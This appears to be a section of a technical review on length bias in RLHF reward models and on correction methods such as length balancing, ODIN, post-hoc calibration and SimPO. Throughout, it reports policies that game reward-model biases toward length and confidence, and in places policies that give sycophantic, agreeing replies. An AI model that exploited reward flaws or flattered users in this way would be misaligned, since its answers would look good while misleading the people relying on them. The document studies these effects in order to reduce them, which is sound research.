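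Like the regressions, this method finds features that correlate with winning but may not cause it. Wedgwood and colleagues also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer from the main dataset, because correctness would decide most of those comparisons. This makes matters of taste easier to find, but it also removes cases where a judge might choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

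## Correcting length bias in the data and in reward model training

When a test shows that a reward model overvalues length, developers can change the preference pairs, the training objective or both. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a sensible target: length alone should not change an answer's score when its correctness stays the same, and wordiness should not make a wrong answer outscore a correct one. It also cites evidence that existing corrections often overshoot and make the tuned models worse. One reason may be that most methods are designed to achieve something easier to measure, such as zero correlation between score and length.

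### Balancing pairs by length

The simplest correction leaves the training objective alone and removes pairs. Singhal and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. For every pair, subtract the rejected answer's length from the chosen answer's, and sort the pairs into bins ten tokens wide.
2. Compare each bin with its mirror image, for example chosen answers that are 20 tokens longer with chosen answers that are 20 tokens shorter.
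3. Randomly discard pairs from the fuller bin until the two match.

After balancing, always picking the longer answer is right half the time, whatever the gap in length. But if the longer answer wins 63.1% of the pairs, as in RLCD, balancing discards at least 26% of them.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, followed by the within-prompt correlation of its scores with length.

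| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Answers to other prompts added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left accuracy only slightly above guessing. On RLCD, it hardly changed the correlation. The third row shows a related method that keeps only the pairs on which a first reward model had low confidence, about half of the total. This method lowered accuracy on all three datasets and substantially reduced the correlation only on Stack Exchange.

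The earlier worked example shows why balancing is unreliable. Its annotators choose the longer answer in 80% of the pairs where it is more correct and 40% of those where it is less correct, which gives a weight of 0.49 on length and 0.90 on correctness. Randomly discarding some of the longer answer's wins lowers its log-odds of winning by the same amount in both kinds of pair, so only the weight on length changes.

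| Pairs where the longer answer is more correct | Longer answer wins, before balancing | Weight on length, before | Weight on length, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.49 | −0.36 |

The first row is the evenly split dataset from earlier, where balancing discards nothing. In the last row, the reward model learns to penalise length, although its annotators preferred longer answers. Balancing can produce such a penalty even when annotators are unbiased. If they pick the more correct answer 71% of the time regardless of length, and the longer answer is more correct in three quarters of the pairs, balancing moves the weight on length from 0 to −0.43.

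Balancing in effect assumes that the longer answer is better half the time. This may be harmless when a dataset has other clear signs of quality. On Stack Exchange, the policy tuned with the balanced reward model wrote an average of 148 tokens, down from 203 before tuning, and simulated annotators preferred it to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the balanced version only 44% of the time.

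### Adding answers to other prompts

A reward model can score responses by length without using the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models use the prompt. They trained models on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and then replaced each test prompt with a random one. A model based on Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct agreed with the labels 62.8% of the time with the right prompts and 60.9% with the random ones. Each of the six models tested chose the same response with both prompts in more than 85% of the pairs.

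Ordinary preference data don't discourage this, because both answers in a pair address the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues therefore added pairs in which only one answer addresses the prompt. They labelled a prompt's original rejected answer as chosen and the chosen answer to a different prompt as rejected. For example, if the prompt asks about parking fines, a poor answer about parking fines is labelled as chosen and a good answer about the Hubble telescope as rejected.

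This targets length indirectly, though they did not design it to. The added pairs have a typical rejected answer as the winner and a typical chosen answer as the loser. With one added pair for every original, the average difference in length between winners and losers should be close to zero. As the last row of the first table shows, the correlation fell on all three datasets without any loss of accuracy. The tuned policies' answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230 on WebGPT, with no clear change in the win rate, but on RLCD they grew from 94 to 112 tokens and did worse.

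Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a causal argument for the same approach in *RRM* (robust reward model). In their account, a label can be influenced by the contextual signal, which is how well each answer serves the prompt, and by the artefact, which is anything in the answers unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. If the two always rise and fall together, ordinary data can't separate their effects. Changing the prompt while keeping the answers makes this possible, because it changes the contextual signal but not the artefact.

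They combine each prompt and its two answers with four answers from two other randomly chosen prompts, and label the new pairs by rule:

- If only one answer was written for the prompt, that answer wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

This produces 14 new pairs for every original. Many are too easy to be useful for training, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the 700,000 original pairs gave a total of 2.4 million.

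The robust reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary model. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. When the robust model was used to pick the best of eight answers, the selected answers averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 3,072 for the ordinary model. In another test, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data. The robust model was less likely than the ordinary one to pick answers that opened with the phrase.

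Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on the added pairs removes the causal link from artefacts to the preference label, but this claim seems too strong. A reward model could prefer any on-topic answer to any off-topic one, treat two off-topic answers as a tie, and pick the longer of two on-topic answers. This rule fits every added pair perfectly, and it fits the original pairs as well as a pure length rule would. The augmentation makes it harder for a model to ignore the prompt, which evidently helps, but it doesn't prevent the model from relying on length.

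The labelling rule assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its prompt. This can fail for harmful requests, because a polite refusal borrowed from another prompt may be a better reply than a dangerous answer written for the harmful request, yet the rule labels the dangerous answer as the winner.

### Rewriting answers to the same length

Borrowed answers differ from the originals in many ways besides length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use a language model to make more controlled pairs. They rewrite answers to different lengths with the same content, and check whether this flips the reward model's preference between the two original answers. If more than half of the rewrites flip it, they conclude that the model had preferred one answer for its length. They then add a training pair in which the preferred answer is rewritten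 to the length of the other answer, and the other answer is labelled as chosen. They also add pairs of equally long answers in which one has worse content.

This method comes closer than balancing to the relevant comparison, but it uses the reward model suspected of length bias to determine which labels to reverse. If shortening an answer about parking fines removes the appeal deadline, the model's preference should flip, and reversing the label trains the next model to undervalue the deadline. Kim and colleagues filter the rewrites with a classifier that checks whether the meaning is preserved, so the method depends on how well that classifier detects small omissions.

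### A second model that absorbs the bias

Another group of methods keeps the original pairs and gives length somewhere else to go. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues train two reward models together as a "product of experts":

combined score ∝ main expert's score × bias-only expert's score

The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert has 560 million and a higher learning rate, which should make it learn simple patterns first. The researchers add random noise to its input to make the meaning harder to extract. They train both experts by applying the usual loss to their combined score, then discard the bias-only expert and tune the policy on the main expert alone.

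Multiplying scores is the same as adding their logarithms, so a simplified example can add the two experts' scores. The strength of each training step is one minus the probability that the combined model already gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose the main expert initially scores both answers equally, and the bias-only expert scores the longer answer two points higher. The combined model then gives the longer answer a probability of 88%. If the annotator chose the longer answer, the main expert's training step has a strength of only 0.12, compared with 0.50 if it were training alone. If the annotator chose the shorter answer, the strength is 0.88. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs in which length does not explain the annotator's choice.

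The measured effect was modest. On Anthropic's data, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.28 to 0.22 for a model based on LLaMA and from 0.39 to 0.30 for one based on BLOOMZ. In one of the PPO experiments, answers were about 15% shorter than after ordinary PPO but still 14% longer than the starting model's. Human judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, though Shen and colleagues note that they evaluated only a limited number of samples.

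The method treats whatever a weak model learns quickly as bias, without reference to length. The researchers' results cast doubt on this assumption. They tried BLOOMZ models of four sizes, and the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, always within a percentage point of the main expert's. A rule based on length would not become more accurate as the model grew. The larger bias-only experts must also have learned something about content, and the method discourages the main expert from learning whatever the bias-only expert has learned.

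### Two output heads, one of them discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tell the model explicitly that length is the thing to remove. Their reward model has one body and two output heads, each of which turns the same internal features into a number. One head scores quality (Q) and the other scores length (L). Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- ranking loss = −log σ(Q(chosen) + L(chosen) − Q(rejected) − L(rejected))
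- length loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length
- orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|, where w_Q and w_L are the two heads' weights

The ranking loss trains the heads to predict the labels jointly. The length loss pushes everything that correlates with length into the length head, and the orthogonality loss discourages the heads from using the same features. A quality head with all its weights at zero would trivially satisfy the length and orthogonality losses, so Chen and colleagues fix the norm of each head's weights. They discard the length head before tuning the policy.

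On OpenAssistant, the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, though the results broken down by length are less reassuring.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The chosen answer is longer in 66% of these test pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary model picks the longer answer about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%, so ODIN still picks it more often than the annotators did. This may be because Chen and colleagues calculate the correlation that ODIN minimises across a batch of different prompts, separately for chosen and rejected answers. A pooled correlation like this can be zero even if the model scores the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher.

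ODIN still produced better policies. Chen and colleagues ran many PPO experiments and compared the best results at each answer length. Above 210 tokens, ODIN policies beat those tuned on an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

The two-headed design mainly assumes that quality is uncorrelated with length. When longer answers really are better, the length loss moves some of the quality signal into the head that developers discard. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which both balancing and a two-headed design reduced the correlation with length. Both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

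Liu and colleagues compared ODIN with their own robust reward model by using each to label the same policy's answers for DPO. Training on the robust model's labels gave a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.3% for ODIN and 33.5% for an ordinary reward model. But the policy trained with ODIN wrote the shortest answers and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than the one trained with the robust model.

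### Fitting the shape of the bias

A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. Suppose a reward rises until an answer reaches 100 words and falls symmetrically after that. Over answers spread evenly from 0 to 200 words, the reward's correlation with length is zero, even though length completely determines the reward.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues therefore estimate a curve:

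1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the usual bias.
2. They train a small network that sees only an answer's length and tries to predict the reward model's score.
3. They resume training the reward model with an extra loss, the absolute correlation between its score and the small network's prediction. Every eight steps they switch between training the reward model and updating the small network, so that the curve keeps up with the changing bias.

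The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token would apply the same correction to the steep and flat parts.

Zhao and colleagues trained all the reward models in the table on the same 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. The last column follows from the models' accuracies and the share of test pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer (58%).

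| Base model | Method | Accuracy, longer answer chosen | Accuracy, shorter answer chosen | Model picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

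With the fitted curve, the Qwen model picked the longer answer about as often as people did, and the Gemma model slightly less often. Overall accuracy barely changed. After DPO with labels from the Qwen reward models, answers averaged 174 tokens with the fitted curve, 244 with ODIN and 254 with the ordinary model. The fitted curve also gave the highest length-controlled win rate, 62.2%, against 58.9% for ODIN and 58.6% for the ordinary model.

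However, a better description of how scores vary with length doesn't show how much of that variation is bias. A 20-token answer may score badly because it leaves out half of what the user needed, so the steep part of the curve may partly reflect real differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's real preferences may depend on length.

### Making scores independent of length

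Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, go beyond correlation and try to make the whole distribution of scores the same at every length. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum, over all pairs of bins, of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It can reflect differences in spread or shape as well as in the average, so it would detect the reward that peaks at 100 words.

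Wang and colleagues want counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's score would stay the same if only its length changed. Testing this directly would require rewritten answers, so they settle for independence between score and length. They acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it. For example, a model could reward length on medical questions and penalise it on trivia, and the two effects could cancel within every bin.

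Requiring scores to be independent of length is also too strict if good answers tend to be longer, because the bins with long answers then contain more good ones and should have higher average scores. A "conditional" version of the method reduces this problem by comparing chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. Long answers can then score higher overall because more of them were chosen.

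For length, Wang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B with PPO and report that both versions did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When they ranked 50 answers to each prompt, a larger λ moved shorter answers towards the top. This trend could reflect a weaker length bias, but a λ that is too large could also produce it by penalising length.

In their experiments on other biases, which version of the penalty worked better depended on the bias. In one, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in most of the chosen answers. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty cut this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. But on film reviews that didn't mention acting, the conditional penalty lowered sentiment classification accuracy from 76% to 55%, while the unconditional one raised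 it to 90%.

### Teaching a reward model to read length instructions

The methods so far treat length as a bias to remove. Cai and colleagues note that users sometimes ask for a particular length, which makes length part of quality. They found that ordinary reward models, despite strongly preferring long answers, were no better than chance at telling which of two answers obeyed an instruction such as "150 words or less".

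Training directly on pairs where one answer obeys the limit and the other breaks it fixed that quickly, but the models then became worse at judging content. Cai and colleagues' alternative, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, keeps the answer fixed and compares two prompts:

- For a chosen answer, they add a length limit that the answer breaks. The answer should score higher with the original prompt than with the limit.
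- For a rejected answer, they add a limit that the answer meets. The answer should score higher with the limit than with the original prompt.

For example, a chosen answer of 120 words about parking fines should score lower if the prompt also says "50 words or less". The new pairs are mixed with the originals in training and use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Both kinds of new pair are necessary. With only one kind, accuracy on content stayed between 50% and 59%, possibly because the models learned that any mention of a limit is bad, or that any mention is good. Cai and colleagues also pointed out at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations that the method needs no outside language model to create its data.

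To separate the effect of content from that of length, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better answer longer and once with it shorter. On this test, the new reward models were right 70% to 73% of the time. Across six base models, they beat ordinary reward models by 10 to 17 percentage points and ODIN by 6 to 13. Their scores changed the least when the researchers rewrote chosen answers at three lengths with the same meaning.

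It is less clear why this works. The two sides of each new pair contain the same answer, so any bonus for its length cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The new loss is therefore the same whether a model adds a point for every extra word or adds nothing. Only the original pairs affect that bonus, and they still favour it. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model that learns about length explicitly will stop using it implicitly. If that is wrong for some dataset or model, nothing else in the objective removes the bias. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether the benefit holds for larger ones.

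### Methods with a mathematical guarantee

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when bias can in principle be separated from quality. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and answer, and that some of these depend on a measured attribute, such as length, while the rest are independent of it. They prove that a model of this process can recover the independent variables, up to a reversible transformation, if the text determines all the hidden variables exactly and the dependent ones vary enough with the attribute. Developers can then train the reward model on the recovered variables alone.

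The guarantee's usefulness depends on its definition of bias, which counts anything that depends on length as spurious. Where correctness rises with length, a method that satisfied the theorem exactly could discard correctness too. The theorem is more reassuring for data in which a researcher has varied length separately from correctness.

A second theorem uses differences between annotators instead of a measurement of length. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and under further conditions the variables that all the annotators share can be recovered. These shared variables are exactly the aspects of real quality if every annotator responds to all of those aspects and no bias is common to all the annotators. Length can then be identified as a bias if at least one annotator doesn't care about it, because it won't be among the shared variables.

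If every annotator favours longer answers, though, the method cannot distinguish length from a real component of quality. In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers and experts each favoured longer answers as a group, so combining their judgements would help the method only if some individuals in either group ignored length.

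## Correcting a trained reward model or the policy, and how corrections fail

Many developers use reward models that someone else trained, and retraining one is expensive. They can instead correct the reward model's scores, edit its internal calculations or change how the policy learns from preference pairs. These corrections are cheap, and several shorten answers as intended, but a correction can pass its test and still make the tuned policy worse.

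### A fixed penalty for length

The simplest correction subtracts the same amount for every character or token:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α × length of y

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried α = 0.001 per character on 33 reward models, and the models' average RewardBench score rose by just over two points.

α is hard to choose because reward models use different scales. In *One Bias After Another*, one reward model scored chosen answers on RewardBench 2 an average of 2.8 points higher than rejected ones, while a second model's average gap was 20.2 points. At α = 0.001, an answer 600 characters longer loses 0.6 points, about a fifth of the first gap but only 3% of the second.

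The best α also depends on how much the answers differ in length, and they differ more on AlpacaEval than on RewardBench. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 language models on AlpacaEval, the same penalty lowered one reward model's correlation with the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking from 0.89 to 0.72 but had almost no effect on another's.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

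Huang and colleagues' own method, post-hoc calibration, estimates the correction from the scores themselves. It treats each score as the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on length. If quality is the same on average at every length, then the average score at each length shows the size of the bonus. The method also needs plenty of answers of similar length and a bonus that changes gradually. It works as follows:

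1. Score a large set of answers and record each one's length.
2. For each answer, find the answers closest to it in length, for example the nearest third of the set.
3. Fit a straight line to their scores, giving more weight to closer answers. One halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood has a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge has a weight of zero.
4. Read the line's value at the answer's own length. This is the fitted score.
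5. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from the curve.
6. Subtract the fitted score from the original score.

Here is an invented example with three answers to a question about parking fines:

| Answer | Words | Original score | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 150 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Long | 400 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

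The long answer has the highest original score, but the short one ranks first after the correction because its score was high for its length. The fitted score rises by 1.3 points between 50 and 150 words but by only 0.2 between 150 and 400. A fixed penalty that matched the first rise would subtract 0.013 points per word, which would lower the long answer by 3.25 points relative to the medium one.

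The best version of the method, which applies the fixed penalty before fitting the curve, raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across the 33 reward models. The curve alone raised them by 2.93. Part of the gain probably comes from the benchmark itself, because the shorter answer is correct in 60% of its comparisons. Consistent with this, subtracting 1.4 times the fitted score, which should tilt the scores towards short answers, gained slightly more than subtracting it once.

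The results from tuning are more persuasive. Huang and colleagues scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and tuned two models with DPO. The table shows the results for one of their two reward models.

| Scores used for DPO | Llama 3 8B: length-controlled win rate | Llama 3 8B: average characters | Gemma 2 9B: length-controlled win rate | Gemma 2 9B: average characters |
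|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| Fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Fitted curve | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

The fixed penalty achieved most of the improvement. The fitted curve's main advantage is that it adapts to each reward model's scale, so developers don't have to tune α.

### Current reward models may penalise length

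These corrections were designed for reward models that overvalue long answers, but some newer reward models undervalue them. *One Bias After Another* audited five reward models with school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was the short version or the wordy one.

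An older reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when it was ordinary, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several of the newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

The four newer models' scores still had pooled correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 with length on RewardBench 2. A developer who relied on those figures might add a length penalty to a model that already penalises wordiness.

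### Editing a reward model's internal features

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and calculates the score from that. *One Bias After Another* removes the part of this state that distinguishes wordy answers from concise ones. The researchers average the internal states for each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p. They then edit the internal state h of every new answer before the model scores it:

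edited h = h − (p · h) p

If the state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and p pointed along the first, the edited state would be (0, 4), so the score could no longer depend on the first number.

For the DeBERTa model, the edit lowered the pooled correlation on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. For models that penalised wordiness, it slightly raised the scores of long answers. The edit can correct in either direction because it removes the feature whether the model rewards or penalises it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, though one model lost almost two points.

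The same approach reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty but did not work well for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement with the user also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores an answer, they set these neurons, which make up less than 2% of the total, to their median values, so that the neurons contribute the same amount to every score regardless of the answer's length.

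They compared this with the two simpler corrections. The table shows accuracy for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B.

| Correction | RewardBench, longer answer chosen | RewardBench, shorter answer chosen | RM-Bench, correct answer more elaborate | RM-Bench, incorrect answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
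| Fitted curve | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron edit | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

On RM-Bench, correcting the reward model with the fitted curve reversed its bias. Before the correction, the model was much more accurate when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and after it, the model was much more accurate when the incorrect answer did.

Shinoda and colleagues stress that their edit avoids this trade-off, but with FsfairX it does so mainly because it changes very little. After DPO, Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate was 39.5% with the edited model's labels, 37.8% with the unedited model's labels, and 44.0% with the fixed penalty. The neuron edit improved the ordinary win rate, which the other two corrections lowered.

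### Changing the policy's objective

DPO has no separate scores to correct, so the correction has to go into its loss. Park and colleagues start by subtracting α × length from the reward that the policy maximises. The derivation then runs as it does for ordinary DPO and gives

loss = −log σ(D + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

where D is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, as in ordinary DPO.

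Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. The length term adds 1, so at the start of training, when D is zero, the formula gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning. The training step then has a strength of 0.27, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.73. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where length doesn't explain the preference. The bias-only expert in *Loose lips sink ships* does the same, but here the developer sets the effect of length in advance.

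At the same β, the length term made answers much shorter without a significant change in win rate. The benefit is clearer when the two methods are compared at the same answer length. Ordinary DPO needed a large β to keep its answers short, which also limited other changes to the policy. Length-regularised DPO produced answers of the same length with a smaller β, and its win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

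Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token. This deals with the extra terms that a longer answer contributes to DPO's sum. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of DPO, gives the full loss:

loss = −log σ((β / length of chosen) × log π(chosen | x) − (β / length of rejected) × log π(rejected | x) − γ)

Here γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 100-token answer totals −50 and a 300-token answer totals −150, but both average −0.5 and so receive the same reward.

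*SimPO* reports that without the division by length, the tuned model gave the rejected answer a higher reward in pairs where the chosen answer was shorter. Its likelihoods also rose much more strongly with length. The full method, which keeps the division, beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 without making answers substantially longer.

SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, which removes an arithmetical advantage of length but leaves the annotators' preferences in the data. If annotators reliably chose long answers, the policy can still learn habits that lead to long answers, such as opening with the introduction to a list. SimPO also drops the starting model π₀ from the loss, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to that model.

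### When a calibration passes its own test

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) used best-of-64 selection to retest post-hoc calibration and the removal of a length direction. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, before and after each correction.

On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration lowered the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But the within-prompt correlations, which matter more for best-of-N, did not follow the same pattern. The last two columns show how often the corrected model's picks beat the original model's, with length controlled.

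| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After removing a direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
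| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer models gave higher scores to shorter answers to the same prompt. In three of the four, the correlation between length and score was also stronger than before calibration.

This can happen because calibration fits one curve to the answers to all prompts. In the invented example below, the reward model slightly favours longer answers to each prompt. It also gives much higher scores to all the answers about parking fines, which happen to be longer. The fitted scores come from one straight line fitted to all six points.

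| Prompt | Words | Original score | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 20 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 40 | 1.1 | 1.12 | −0.02 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 60 | 1.2 | 1.34 | −0.14 |
| How do I contest a parking fine? | 200 | 3.0 | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| How do I contest a parking fine? | 220 | 3.1 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
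| How do I contest a parking fine? | 240 | 3.2 | 3.30 | −0.10 |

Within each prompt, the original score rises by 0.005 points per word. The line fitted to both prompts together rises by about 0.011 points per word, mostly because of the gap between the two prompts. Subtracting that line from the scores leaves a penalty of about 0.006 points per word within each prompt. The pooled correlation between score and length falls to zero, but the within-prompt correlation goes from 1 to −1.

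The error can also go the other way. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers to the same question after calibration. In the four newer models, this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whether that had favoured long or short answers. One likely reason is that harder problems have longer answers and lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downwards and subtracting it raises the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones. The AllenAI model picked the correct answer 71.5% of the time before calibration and 67.9% after.

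Removing a direction did better in most of these tests, but the comparison favoured it. For AlpacaEval, the researchers had estimated the direction from the longest and shortest answers to the same prompts, so it already reflected within-prompt differences. Some of the researchers had also developed the removal method. Even so, removing the direction made the AllenAI model's picks worse.

### How pressure moves to another feature

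A correction can remove length bias and still do harm, because tuning then relies more on the reward model's other biases, such as a preference for confident answers. Confident answers tend to be shorter, since models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure.

Suppose that length and confidence follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model adds 0.2 points per standard deviation of each. In the ideal policy, the averages move by

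shift in confidence = (weight on confidence − 0.5 × weight on length) / β

shift in length = (weight on length − 0.5 × weight on confidence) / β

With β = 0.1, the shifts in standard deviations are:

| Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (original) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 (bias removed) | −1 | 2 |
| −0.2 (overcorrected) | −3 | 3 |

The weight on confidence is the same in every row. In the first row, the length bonus partly offsets this weight because longer answers contain more hedging. Removing the bonus doubles the shift in confidence.

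*Reward Bias Substitution* looked for this effect in real training by tuning Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, with four runs at each setting.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | Stated confidence | Accuracy on trivia questions | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
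| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The largest penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. The penalty caused both changes, since tuning without one had left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged.

The experiment shows the harm more clearly than its cause. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused either change. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

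A length penalty might also favour sycophancy. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

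*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. The proof constructs four starting policies and applies the same corrected reward model to each. The test results are identical, but tuning succeeds without side effects in the first case, succeeds but increases another bias in the second, shifts the bias harmfully in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The outcome depends on which answers the policy tends to write, which a fixed test set does not capture.

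The proposed remedy is to tune one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare their answers. The comparison should cover quality, length, confidence, sycophancy and any other features that might have changed. None of the 30 published works on mitigation the researchers surveyed reported all of this.

This is good advice, and following it with best-of-N takes fairly little compute. But the guarantee requires a measure of true quality, which is easy to get for trivia but very hard for open-ended advice. The guarantee also covers only the features someone thought to measure.

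### Questions that need long answers

Even a correction with no side effects can fail if it treats every question alike, because some questions need longer answers than others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this is why corrected reward models often become less accurate.

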